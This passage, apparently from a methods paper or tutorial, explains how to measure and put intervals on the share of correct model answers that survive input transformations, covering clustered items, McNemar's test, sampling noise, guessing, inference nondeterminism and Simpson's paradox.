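1. Choose the items and the transformation before seeing any answers, and record which items the rule excludes. Yu and colleagues, for example, left out French questions with too few editable words for two levels of typing errors, so their results describe the questions that remained.
2. Run the model on both versions of every item with the same instructions and settings. Aditi used one prompt and one length limit for all the circuit descriptions.
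3. Grade all the answers by the same standard, without letting the grader know which version each answer came from.
4. Match the two grades for each item and count R, L, G and W.
5. Calculate CR = R / (R + L) and an interval around it.
6. Report the four counts with the result. If the items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, report the number of groups as well.

Blind grading matters most when the grader is a person or a language model. A grader who sees a garbled question may mark the answer more harshly, which would lower CR even if the model's answers were just as good. Shuffling the answers and showing the grader only the original question prevents this.

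Blinding doesn't remove ordinary grading mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of right answers at random, a model that kept every right answer would appear to have a CR of 98%. The usual error bars don't account for these mistakes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied language models as graders and found that standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller when the calculation left out sources of variation such as the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. Regrading a sample of the answers with a different model or prompt would show how much CR depends on those choices.

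Testers could save money by transforming only the items the model originally got right, since CR doesn't use the others. But they would then have no values for G and W, so they couldn't calculate the transformed accuracy, the recovery rate or the CR in the reverse direction.

### The interval for R / (R + L)

The sample size for CR is n = R + L, the number of originally correct items. In the toy case, n is 800 rather than 1,000 because the model originally got the other 200 photographs wrong. A model with 20% accuracy on the same photographs would have n = 200, and its interval would be about twice as wide for the same CR. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, makes the same point about recall, the share of true cases that a classifier finds. The sample size for recall is the number of true cases, regardless of how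 many other texts the researchers labelled.

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion uses the normal distribution:

CR ± 1.96 × √(CR × (1 − CR) / n)

This interval works poorly when n is small or CR is close to 1. In Anglin's simulations with a true proportion of 95% and a sample of 20, the interval contained the true value only 66% of the time. It can also extend above 100%, and it shrinks to zero width if the model keeps all its correct answers.

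The Wilson interval avoids these problems. It contains every possible value of the true CR that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that possible value instead of from the observed share. In terms of the counts, the 95% interval is

centre = (R + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(R × L / n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

The centre is the proportion of answers retained after adding about two retained and two lost answers to the data, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%. For the toy classifier, the centre is 721.92 / 803.84 = 89.8% and the half-width is 2.1 points, so the interval runs from 87.7% to 91.9%. The normal formula gives 87.9% to 92.1%, which is almost the same because 800 is a large sample.

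Current guidance differs on which interval to use. Miller recommends standard errors based on the normal distribution for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised tests have only tens or hundreds of questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. For CR, these seem the better default, because even a long test can leave few items that the model originally answered correctly, and CR is often close to 1.

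Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian method for four-way tables that treats every possible set of four probabilities as equally plausible before the test. Under that assumption, CR has a beta distribution with parameters R + 1 and L + 1 after the test, so G and W don't affect this interval either. For the toy case, the middle 95% of the distribution again runs from 87.7% to 91.9%.

### How many items are needed

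Solving the normal formula for n gives the number of originally correct items needed for a half-width h:

n = 1.96² × CR × (1 − CR) / h²

For an expected CR of 0.95 and a half-width of two points, n = 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456. Dividing by the baseline accuracy gives the total number of items to test:

| Expected CR | Correct items for ±2 points | Total at 80% baseline | Total at 40% baseline |
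|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 456 | 570 | 1,140 |
| 90% | 864 | 1,080 | 2,160 |
| 80% | 1,537 | 1,921 | 3,842 |

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items. A Wilson interval requires slightly more items than the table shows, with about 470 correctly answered items needed in the first row.

A tester who doesn't know the baseline accuracy can run the original inputs first and stop once the model has answered enough of them correctly. This doesn't bias CR, provided the tester decides when to stop without looking at any answers to the transformed versions.

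Detecting a small change in accuracy can take many more items than measuring CR. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference between two sets of paired scores. By this formula, the toy case would need about 2,700 photographs for an 80% chance of detecting the two-point fall at the usual 5% significance level. The 1,000 photographs are enough to measure CR to within about two points.

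### Items that come in groups

The Wilson interval assumes that the originally correct items are independent. Aditi's 295 behaviours came from only 40 programs, and the model wrote all the assertions for a program in one response. If it misread a condition, it could get several behaviours wrong at once.

For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite with neutral names, 128 of the 159 originally correct behaviours survived, a loss rate of 19.5%. The Wilson interval for the loss rate runs from about 14% to 26%. The published interval, which Aditi calculated by resampling whole programs, runs from 8.8% to 30.6%. The other tests show the same pattern:

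| Model and rewrite | Loss rate | Wilson interval | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reordering | 9.7% | 6.3% to 14.6% | 2.6% to 19.3% |
| Qwen, renaming | 10.2% | 6.8% to 15.1% | 4.7% to 16.6% |
| Qwen, brackets | 21.8% | 16.7% to 28.0% | 10.5% to 34.1% |
| DeepSeek, reordering | 16.1% | 11.1% to 22.8% | 8.4% to 24.5% |
| DeepSeek, renaming | 19.5% | 14.1% to 26.3% | 8.8% to 30.6% |
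| DeepSeek, brackets | 27.0% | 20.7% to 34.4% | 17.1% to 36.9% |

The published intervals are between 1.4 and 2.1 times as wide as they would be if the behaviours were independent. In DeepSeek's renaming test, the 159 behaviours provide about as much information as 50 independent ones. The losses are still substantial, but this test can't distinguish a model that loses one right answer in ten from one that loses three in ten.

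Miller found similar differences in accuracy scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error for an Anthropic model was three times as large after allowing for the grouping of questions by passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The size of the correction depends on how similar the results within a group are.

Applied to the originally correct items, Miller's clustered standard error can be written as

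SE = √(Σ (R_g − CR × n_g)²) / n

where n_g is the number of originally correct items in group g, R_g is the number of those that the model retained, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose ten programs each have four originally correct behaviours, and the model loses all four in one program. CR is 36 / 40 = 90%. The sum is 9 × 0.4² + 3.6² = 14.4, so the standard error is √14.4 / 40, or 9.5 points. Treating the 40 behaviours as independent gives 4.7 points. The grouped figure is twice as large because each program's four behaviours share the same fate, so the test contains ten independent results rather than 40.

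Survey researchers call the increase in variance the design effect. If groups are of similar size, it is roughly

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

where m is the number of originally correct items per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With ρ = 0.1 and ten correct items per group, the design effect is 1.9, so the 456 correct items in the earlier example become about 866. New groups therefore add more information than extra items from the same groups. Anglin calculates that 400 items with a proportion of 90% and ρ = 0.1 give a half-width of 4.3 points in groups of ten, but 9.3 points in groups of 50.

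### The clustered bootstrap

Aditi's published intervals come from a clustered bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with new programs by drawing repeatedly from the existing ones. For the renaming test it works as follows:

1. Keep each program together with the before-and-after results for all its behaviours.
2. Draw 40 programs at random from the 40, putting each back after drawing it. Some programs will appear several times and others not at all.
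3. Add up R and L over the drawn programs, counting a program twice if it appears twice, and calculate L / (R + L).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 loss rates.
5. Sort the loss rates and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Aditi doesn't state step 3 explicitly, but adding the counts before dividing is the natural choice, since the published loss rates also pool all the behaviours. This step lets the number of originally correct behaviours vary between draws, as it would between real studies.

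Miller regards bootstrapping as unnecessary for a simple average with many questions. Bootstrapping is more useful for conditional robustness (CR) with grouped items, where both the numerator and the denominator vary from sample to sample. Resampling individual behaviours instead of whole programs would break up the groups and give an interval that is too narrow.

Even clustered bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few groups. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) compares image-classification methods across ten datasets. In its simulation, the interval from step 5 contained the true value 89.3% of the time instead of 95%. Multiplying the bootstrap's standard error by a value from Student's t distribution, which allows for the small number of groups, raised this to about 94%. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that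 a different bootstrap reached between 90.6% and 93.5% with 40 groups, the number in Aditi's study, though this required all ten intervals to contain their true values at once. Aditi's intervals are therefore probably a little too narrow, but much closer to the right width than the Wilson intervals.

Anglin proposes adding one imaginary group to the data, containing one success and one failure, before resampling. For CR, this group would be a program with one retained and one lost behaviour. In simulations with about three texts per person, adding the group brought the clustered bootstrap interval's coverage close to 95%. With about 30 texts per person, the interval was still too narrow, and a Wilson interval that divided n by the design effect and allowed for the small number of people worked better.

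Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. It was the only method in their comparison that gave accurate intervals for small, grouped samples. However, they generated the test data from the same kind of model, which favours the Bayesian method, and they didn't test an adjusted Wilson interval.

A related approach is a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much results vary between groups or items. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, favour such models partly because they also estimate how difficult each item is. However, they require an extra assumption. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a simple mixed model uses one figure for the variation between groups, while Miller's formula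 still works if the items are closely related in some groups and hardly related in others.

Readers can't run a bootstrap if a publication gives only the totals, but they can calculate a cautious interval from the number of groups. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 52 as the sample size in the Wilson formula for 670 answers to 52 prompts, because the individual grades no longer existed. Using 40 programs as the sample size for DeepSeek's renaming test gives an interval of 10% to 34% for the loss rate, slightly wider than the published interval.

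### What McNemar's test answers

McNemar's test, described earlier, compares only L with G, so it can detect a change in accuracy but can't show whether CR is high. In the table below, the first row is the toy case and the other two are invented:

| R | L | G | W | CR | McNemar's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 80 | 60 | 140 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 840 | 20% | 0.11 |
| 890 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 98.9% | 0.002 |

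The first two models have the same p-value, although one kept most of its correct answers and the other lost most of them. The third has the highest CR, but it is also the only model whose accuracy changed significantly, because all ten of its changes were from correct to incorrect.

In Aditi's renaming test on Qwen, the model lost 21 behaviours and gained 18. This gives p = 0.75, so there is no evidence of a change in accuracy, even though the model lost 10.2% of its right answers.

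McNemar's test also assumes independent items. For DeepSeek's renaming test, with 31 losses and 60 gains, it gives p = 0.003, which would be strong evidence that neutral names improve accuracy if the items were independent. Aditi's program-level interval for the change in accuracy runs from −2.5 to +21.6 points, so the data are also compatible with no improvement. Of the six tests, only Qwen's added-brackets test had an interval for the change in accuracy that excluded zero. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for these calculations, likewise resamples whole groups when items are related.

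Comparing the interval with a requirement that the tester set in advance is more informative than testing whether the loss rate is zero. Testing for zero is of little use because, if a model's answers repeat exactly, a single genuine loss proves that the rate is above zero. The toy classifier would pass if it needed a CR of at least 85%, because its whole interval lies above that figure, but it would fail if it needed 95%.

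### Items with unequal numbers of variants

When some items have more variants than others, averaging over items can give a different CR from averaging over pairs. Suppose a model answers 100 original questions correctly. Fifty of them have one paraphrase each, and the model still answers correctly on 49 of those paraphrases. The other 50 have nine paraphrases each, and the model still answers correctly on 360 of the resulting 450 pairs.

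Over pairs, CR is (49 + 360) / 500 = 81.8%. Over items, it is the average of 98% and 80%, or 89%. The second figure is the average CR defined earlier, which gives each question equal weight. The first gives a question with nine paraphrases nine times as much weight as a question with one.

Averaging over items makes sense when the number of paraphrases per question is arbitrary, for example because a checker rejected more rewordings of some questions than of others. Averaging over pairs makes sense when that number reflects how often people ask each question. Aditi's figures pool behaviours, so a program with eight originally correct behaviours counts eight times as much as a program with one.

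In either case, the 500 pairs are not 500 independent results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. If several questions also share a passage, testers should resample whole passages, as Yu and colleagues did for questions from the same source.

### When the model loses nothing

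If a model keeps all n of its correct answers, the estimated loss rate is zero, but the true rate could still be above zero. The normal interval is useless here because its width is zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the bootstrap has the same problem, because every resample of a sample without losses also has no losses.

If the true loss rate is p and the items are independent, the probability of seeing no loss in n correct items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest loss rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

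(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A model that keeps all 300 of its correct answers therefore has a loss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If it keeps all of 20, the limit is about 15% by the approximation and 13.9% exactly. Since n counts only the originally correct items, a model with 30% baseline accuracy on a 1,000-item test has an n of 300, and the limit is still about 1% if it loses none of them.

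This limit is one-sided, so it allows a 5% chance of error in one direction only. The upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval is higher, at 3.84 / (n + 3.84), or about 1.3% for 300 items.

If the 300 right answers came from 40 programs, they would support a weaker conclusion. The tester would have seen 40 independent programs without a loss, so up to about 3 / 40 = 7.5% of similar programs could contain one. The average loss rate per program can't exceed that share, because programs without a loss have a rate of zero. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 programs, unless the tester assumes that behaviours in the same program are independent.

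## Randomness in the model's answers

The toy classifier gives the same label every time it sees the same photograph, so the one-pixel shift must have caused all 80 of its losses. Many language models give different answers from run to run, so a tester who runs each version of a question once would blame the transformation for some losses that would have happened without it.

A model's latent correctness probability on an item is its chance of answering that item correctly on one run. "Latent" means that testers can't observe the probability directly and have to estimate it from repeated runs. Let p be this probability for the original input and q for the transformed one. If the two runs are independent, the model is right on both with probability p × q. Writing E for the average over all items, the expected share of items right both times is E[pq] and the expected share right on the original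 is E[p], so

CR = E[pq] / E[p]

If the tester doesn't change the input at all, q equals p:

unchanged-input CR = E[p²] / E[p]

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model's latent correctness probability is 0.9 on half of them and 0.3 on the other half. On average, two runs of the same questions give:

| Questions | Right on the first run | Right on both runs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with p = 0.9 | 450 | 405 |
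| 500 with p = 0.3 | 150 | 45 |
| All 1,000 | 600 | 450 |

The unchanged-input CR is 450 / 600 = 75%, which means the model misses a quarter of the questions it first answered correctly, even though the input is the same. Its accuracy stays at 60% because it also correctly answers about 150 questions that it got wrong the first time.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how large this effect is. E[p²] equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p, and the average p is the baseline accuracy a, so

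unchanged-input CR = a + Var(p) / a

A model with 60% accuracy has an unchanged-input CR of 60% if it has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. If it always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, its unchanged-input CR is 100%.

A result in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) allows a rough guess between these extremes. Wang pooled the answers of models with similar accuracy and found that success rates on individual questions roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters a and 1 − a, where a is the models' accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped, with most success rates near 0 or 1. Its variance is a(1 − a) / 2, which gives an unchanged-input CR of (1 + a) / 2. At 80% accuracy that is 90%, the same as the toy classifier's CR after the shift, so a language model could match the toy result even with no transformation.

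The true figure for a particular model may be quite different. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, makes answers repeat more often. Wang also found that the curve fits poorly when a model scores close to chance on a multiple-choice test.

Tests of AI agents already use a related measure. *τ-bench* (2024), which covers tasks such as customer service, reports "pass^k", the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed. Unchanged-input CR is pass^2 divided by pass^1. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by the average success rate and calls the result robustness. This ratio is the chance that two further attempts succeed given that one did, although the paper describes it as the probability that all three succeed.

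### Guessing

Suppose a model reliably answers 40% of the questions on a four-option test correctly and guesses at random on the rest, choosing afresh each time. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets those 400 right, plus about 150 by luck. On a second run, it gets the same 400 right, but only about a quarter of the 150, or 37.5. Its CR is 437.5 / 550, or about 80%, even though the only correct answers it lost were lucky guesses.

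With ten options instead of four, the same model would have a CR of about 88%, because fewer of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. On questions that require a written answer, where lucky guesses are rare, its CR would be close to 100%.

The loss rate from guessing has a simple formula. In this example, every wrong answer was a guess, and a new guess among m options succeeds with probability 1 / m. The model therefore gains (1 − a) / m of all items on the second run. Since its expected accuracy is the same on both runs, it must lose the same share on average, which gives

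loss rate from guessing = (1 − a) / (a × m)

If a model repeats its guess whenever it sees the same question, it loses no correct answers when the test is rerun. Shuffling the options can still expose the guesses. For example, if the model picks option C whenever it doesn't know the answer, those guesses will be right only when the shuffle puts the right answer at C.

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the options in MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge. For ten language models, they measured the share of questions answered correctly in both the original and the shuffled order, averaged over two shuffles. Dividing this share by the original accuracy gives CR. The table compares the resulting loss rates for five of the models with the formula for guessing:

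| Model | Original accuracy | Measured loss rate | Loss rate from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.0% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.4% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 54.7% | 27.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 51.7% | 26.5% | 23.4% |

Guessing could account for nearly all the losses of the two Llama 3 models. This doesn't prove that they were guessing, because a model whose answers are better than guesses but still depend on the order of the options could lose the same total. Falcon lost 6.5 points more than the formula predicts, so the shuffle probably also changed some correct answers that weren't pure guesses.

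Gupta and colleagues propose scoring models by the share of questions they answer correctly in both the original and shuffled orders, partly because this gives less credit for luck. This score can't exceed the original accuracy, and it is lower whenever a model loses any correct answers after shuffling, even if it gains just as many on other questions. The score was lower than the original accuracy for all ten models, but that doesn't establish that they were less accurate on the shuffled tests.

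### Irrelevant text before the question

Zhang and colleagues had to separate this randomness from the effect of padding the input with invented words. They tested eight models on 1,690 questions sampled from MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA (difficult science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered each question 20 times without the padding and 20 times with it. The padded runs used ten passages of about 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), with two runs per passage.

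For each question, the share of right answers without padding is an estimate of p, and the share with padding is an estimate of q. The researchers define two measures:

instability = the average of |q − p| over all questions

worst-tail degradation = the average of p − q over the 10% of questions with the largest falls

Instability counts improvements and declines alike, whereas worst-tail degradation measures only declines. Chance would push both above zero even if the padding had no effect. A model with a true success rate of 50% on a question might answer it correctly in 12 of 20 plain runs and 9 of 20 padded runs, an apparent fall of 15 percentage points. Such errors cancel out in an ordinary average but not in instability, which averages absolute values. Worst-tail degradation is further inflated because selecting the questions with the largest measured falls favours those with the unluckiest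 padded runs.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the noise floor, the value that chance alone would produce, with a bootstrap:

1. For each question, take only the 20 results without padding.
2. Draw 20 results at random from these, putting each one back before the next draw, and treat them as the plain runs.
3. Draw two more results for each of ten imaginary passages, again from the original 20, and treat them as the padded runs.
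4. Calculate instability and worst-tail degradation from these invented data, in which the padding has no effect by design.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a total of 1,000 times and average the results to get the two noise floors.
6. Subtract the noise floors from the values measured in the real experiment.

For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the measured instability was 4.6 points and its noise floor was 2.2, leaving 2.4. The measured worst-tail degradation was 20.6 points and its noise floor was 10.6, leaving 10.0. Chance alone would be expected to produce about half of each measured figure.

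After this correction, the results for GPT-5.5 and Mistral Large 3 were as follows, with all changes in percentage points:

| Model and test | Accuracy without padding | Net change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.9% | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
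| GPT-5.5, SimpleQA | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, Humanity's Last Exam | 5.1% | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, SimpleQA | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5's instability was eight times its net change. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell visibly on three of the tests, but even there the net change showed little of how much worse the model did on individual questions. On SimpleQA, its accuracy fell by less than two points, while its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by more than 50 points.

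The low figures for Humanity's Last Exam are partly a floor effect. Mistral Large 3 answered only about 5% of the questions correctly without padding, so it had few correct answers to lose.

Another check suggests that much of the remaining change is real. The researchers split each model's runs into two random halves and estimated the change on every question separately in each half. If the changes were pure chance, the two sets of estimates would be uncorrelated. On MMLU-Pro, their correlation averaged 0.73 across the eight models. It was weaker in some other cases, such as 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, where the noise floor made up 5.3 of the 6.6 points of measured instability. The affected questions also differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was zero.

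These results come from models answering with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the effect looks larger than it would be in many uses. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering also reduced both measures sharply. Further reasoning did not always help, and performance on some questions still fell sharply with the padding.

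### Randomness at temperature zero

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where it always chooses the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

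A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. Its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which can slightly change the result. Even a tiny difference can change one token, and that may change the rest of the answer. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by adding each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

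Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured how often this changes whether an answer is correct. Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small language model, answered 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming at temperature zero. Rane ran the same questions in the same order after restarting the software, then ran them in two other orders:

| Comparison with standard kernels | Texts that differed | Graded results that flipped |
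|---|---|---|
| Restarting the software | 24.56% | 1.38% |
| Reordering the requests | 29.00% | 1.72% |

With batch-invariant kernels, every restarted or reordered run produced identical text, so no graded results changed. These kernels made the model about 4% slower, though Rane treats that figure as a rough estimate because other jobs were using the same chip.

The flip rate after a restart counts both gains and losses. A restart should not favour either, so about half the flips should be losses, or 0.69% of all questions. With a baseline accuracy of 85.9%, that is about 0.8% of the initially correct answers. This would matter little if a transformation made the model lose a fifth of its correct answers, but it would be a large part of a measured loss of 2%.

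The noise floor also varied with the task. After reordering, about 6% of results flipped on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with less than 0.5% on MMLU. Rane attributes the difference to the length of the mathematical derivations, which gives one changed token more chances to affect the result.

Rane used these floors to test changes in how the software serves the model. Seven of these changes, including one that reuses earlier work when two prompts begin the same way, should have no effect in exact arithmetic. They flipped 1.47% to 1.78% of results with standard kernels, about as many as reordering the requests, and none with batch-invariant kernels. Storing some of the model's intermediate results at lower precision flipped 3.36% with standard kernels and 3.91% with batch-invariant ones. Accuracy with standard kernels barely moved, because this change turned 63 wrong answers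 right and 61 right answers wrong compared with one of the reference runs.

Rane's study is a single-author preprint on one small model, one version of the software and one consumer graphics card, so its floors shouldn't be carried over to other systems. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports different values for two models that choose from fixed lists of options. Restarting the software changed between 0 and 0.92% of 2,400 choices, depending on the model, the software and the number format. One program, llama.cpp, repeated every choice. Some of the changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another.

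Grading can add randomness even when the answers are fixed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines a test in which a language model judges other models' responses. Running the judge again on the same responses moved the overall score by only about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts.

### Measuring losses above the noise floor

The simplest correction uses three runs per item instead of two: the original input, the original again, and the transformed input. Testers select the items that were right on the first run, then compare how many of them are right on the second run and on the third. The difference is the excess loss, the part of the loss rate that ordinary randomness doesn't explain:

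excess loss = unchanged-input CR − CR = E[p × (p − q)] / E[p]

In the earlier example, the model has p = 0.9 on half the questions and p = 0.3 on the rest. If a transformation lowers 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves 0.3 as it is, CR falls from 75% to 67.5%, so the excess loss is 7.5 points. A tester who didn't rerun the unchanged questions would report a loss rate of 32.5%, more than four times as much.

The rerun on unchanged inputs should vary in every way that the transformed run does, except for the transformation itself. If testers restart the server, reorder the requests or regrade the answers for the transformed run, they should do the same for the rerun. Otherwise, the floor will be too low and the transformation will look more harmful than it is.

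One rerun is often too few to estimate the floor. Rane restarted the run three times and compared the results in pairs, which differed by 25 to 62 flipped results. When Rane calculated the floor from only the pair with the fewest flips, the third run failed the test for a harmful change, although its settings had not changed. Rane therefore recommends at least three unchanged runs, including some with the requests reordered. Blagojevich and Sunderland found a similar spread with the 27-billion-parameter model in the most compressed format for their serving software. Restarts changed between 4 and 22 choices, depending on the pair of runs compared.

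Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat the same random draws, but it doesn't remove the problem. Changing the input also changes the model's probabilities, so the same draws can produce different words. Taking the most common answer from many runs gives a more stable result, but it measures the robustness of that combined answer rather than the single random answer users get when they ask a question once.

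#### Estimating p and q by repetition

Excess loss can miss changes that repeated runs would reveal. Suppose the chance of a right answer, p, is 0.5 on every question, and a transformation raises it to 0.7 on half of them and lowers it to 0.3 on the other half. CR is 50% with or without the transformation, so the excess loss is zero. The instability is 20 points, because p has moved by that much on every question. To detect such changes, testers have to run each version of each question several times.

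Suppose the model gets c of n runs right on an original item and d of m runs right on its transformed version. Testers can estimate the terms in the CR formulas as follows, then average each estimate over all items before dividing:

- p: c / n
- pq: (c / n) × (d / m)
- p²: c(c − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The last expression is the share of pairs of different runs in which both answers are right. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that estimates of this kind equal the true value on average. Squaring c / n overestimates it on average, because the square also pairs each run with itself. With five runs and p = 0.5, (c / n)² averages 0.30 instead of 0.25.

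Testing more items doesn't remove this bias, because every item's estimate is too high on average. Wang reports a similar problem on a mathematics test. With five runs per question, an uncorrected estimate of the variation between questions had an error of about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

A few runs per item can be enough to estimate the average excess loss across many items, but identifying individual fragile items takes far more runs per item. With 20 runs of each version and a success rate near 50%, the measured change on one item has a standard error of about 16 points, so a fall of less than about 30 points could easily be chance.

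#### Selecting and measuring with separate runs

Using the same runs to select questions and to measure the model's original accuracy on them exaggerates any fall in accuracy. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. A tester asks each question five times and keeps the ones the model gets right every time, about 31 in total. If the tester then applies a harmless transformation to these questions, the model's accuracy will appear to fall from 100% to about 50%. Rerunning the original questions would also give about 50%, which would show that the transformation had no effect.

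For a second estimate of worst-tail degradation, Zhang and colleagues randomly split the plain runs into two halves and do the same with the padded runs. They use the first halves to find the 10% of questions with the largest falls in success rate, and the second halves to measure how far the success rate fell on those questions. They then swap the halves, average the two results, and repeat the process for 200 random splits.

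This estimate was higher than the bootstrap-corrected one in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and test. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, it was 61.7 points instead of 53.2. The bootstrap correction probably subtracts too much when the real effect is large. If a question's success rate has truly fallen by 60 points, the question is likely to be among the worst 10% even without bad luck, so chance inflates its measured fall by less than the noise floor. The researchers describe the subtraction as a correction for the noise floor, not as an unbiased estimate of the padding's effect.

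## Comparing models of different accuracy

Conditional robustness (CR) scores each model on the items it originally got right, so two models can be scored on different items. A more accurate model usually answers more of the hard items correctly, and those answers may be more likely to turn wrong when the input changes. In the French typing experiment, the answers that turned wrong mostly had narrow margins. This selection effect can give the more accurate model a lower CR score.

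### A reversal

Suppose a test has 500 easy and 500 hard questions. Both models answer every easy question correctly, but the weaker model gets only 20 of the hard ones right, while the stronger gets 300. The testers then paraphrase all the questions:

| | Easy answers retained | Hard answers retained | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 470 of 500 (94%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 482 / 520 = 92.7% |
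| Stronger model | 480 of 500 (96%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 690 / 800 = 86.3% |

The stronger model keeps a larger share of its right answers on both kinds of question, yet its CR is more than six points lower. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happens because each CR is an average of the results on easy and hard questions, weighted by each kind's share of the model's right answers. Hard questions make up 37.5% of the stronger model's right answers but less than 4% of the weaker model's. With the stronger model's weights, the weaker model would have a CR of 0.625 × 94% + 0.375 × 60% = 81.3%.

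Higher accuracy can also raise CR. If a model's results before and after the change are independent, CR equals the transformed accuracy, b, so CR rises with b. A gap in CR between two models of unequal accuracy could therefore reflect either effect of accuracy, or a real difference in stability.

### The 2019 dispute

In 2019, two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether more accurate image classifiers were also more robust.

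Hendrycks and Dietterich compared networks from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Mean corruption error, which counts all errors on corrupted images, fell from 100% to 76.7%. But relative mean corruption error, which counts only the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images, was slightly worse for ResNet-50 (105.0%) than for AlexNet (100%). They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed, and that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on images in general.

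Converting their published figures back into accuracies shows how much this conclusion depends on the measure. Averaged over all 15 corruptions and five severities, the results are roughly:

| | Clean images | Corrupted images | Fall in points | b / a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 21% | 35 | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39% | 37 | 51% |

The two networks lost almost the same number of percentage points, but ResNet-50 kept a much larger fraction of its original accuracy.

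ResNet-50 almost certainly had the higher average CR too. AlexNet's CR can't exceed b / a, or 37%. ResNet-50's CR is at least b, or 39%, unless it was less likely to recognise a corrupted image when it had recognised the clean version than when it hadn't, which would be strange.

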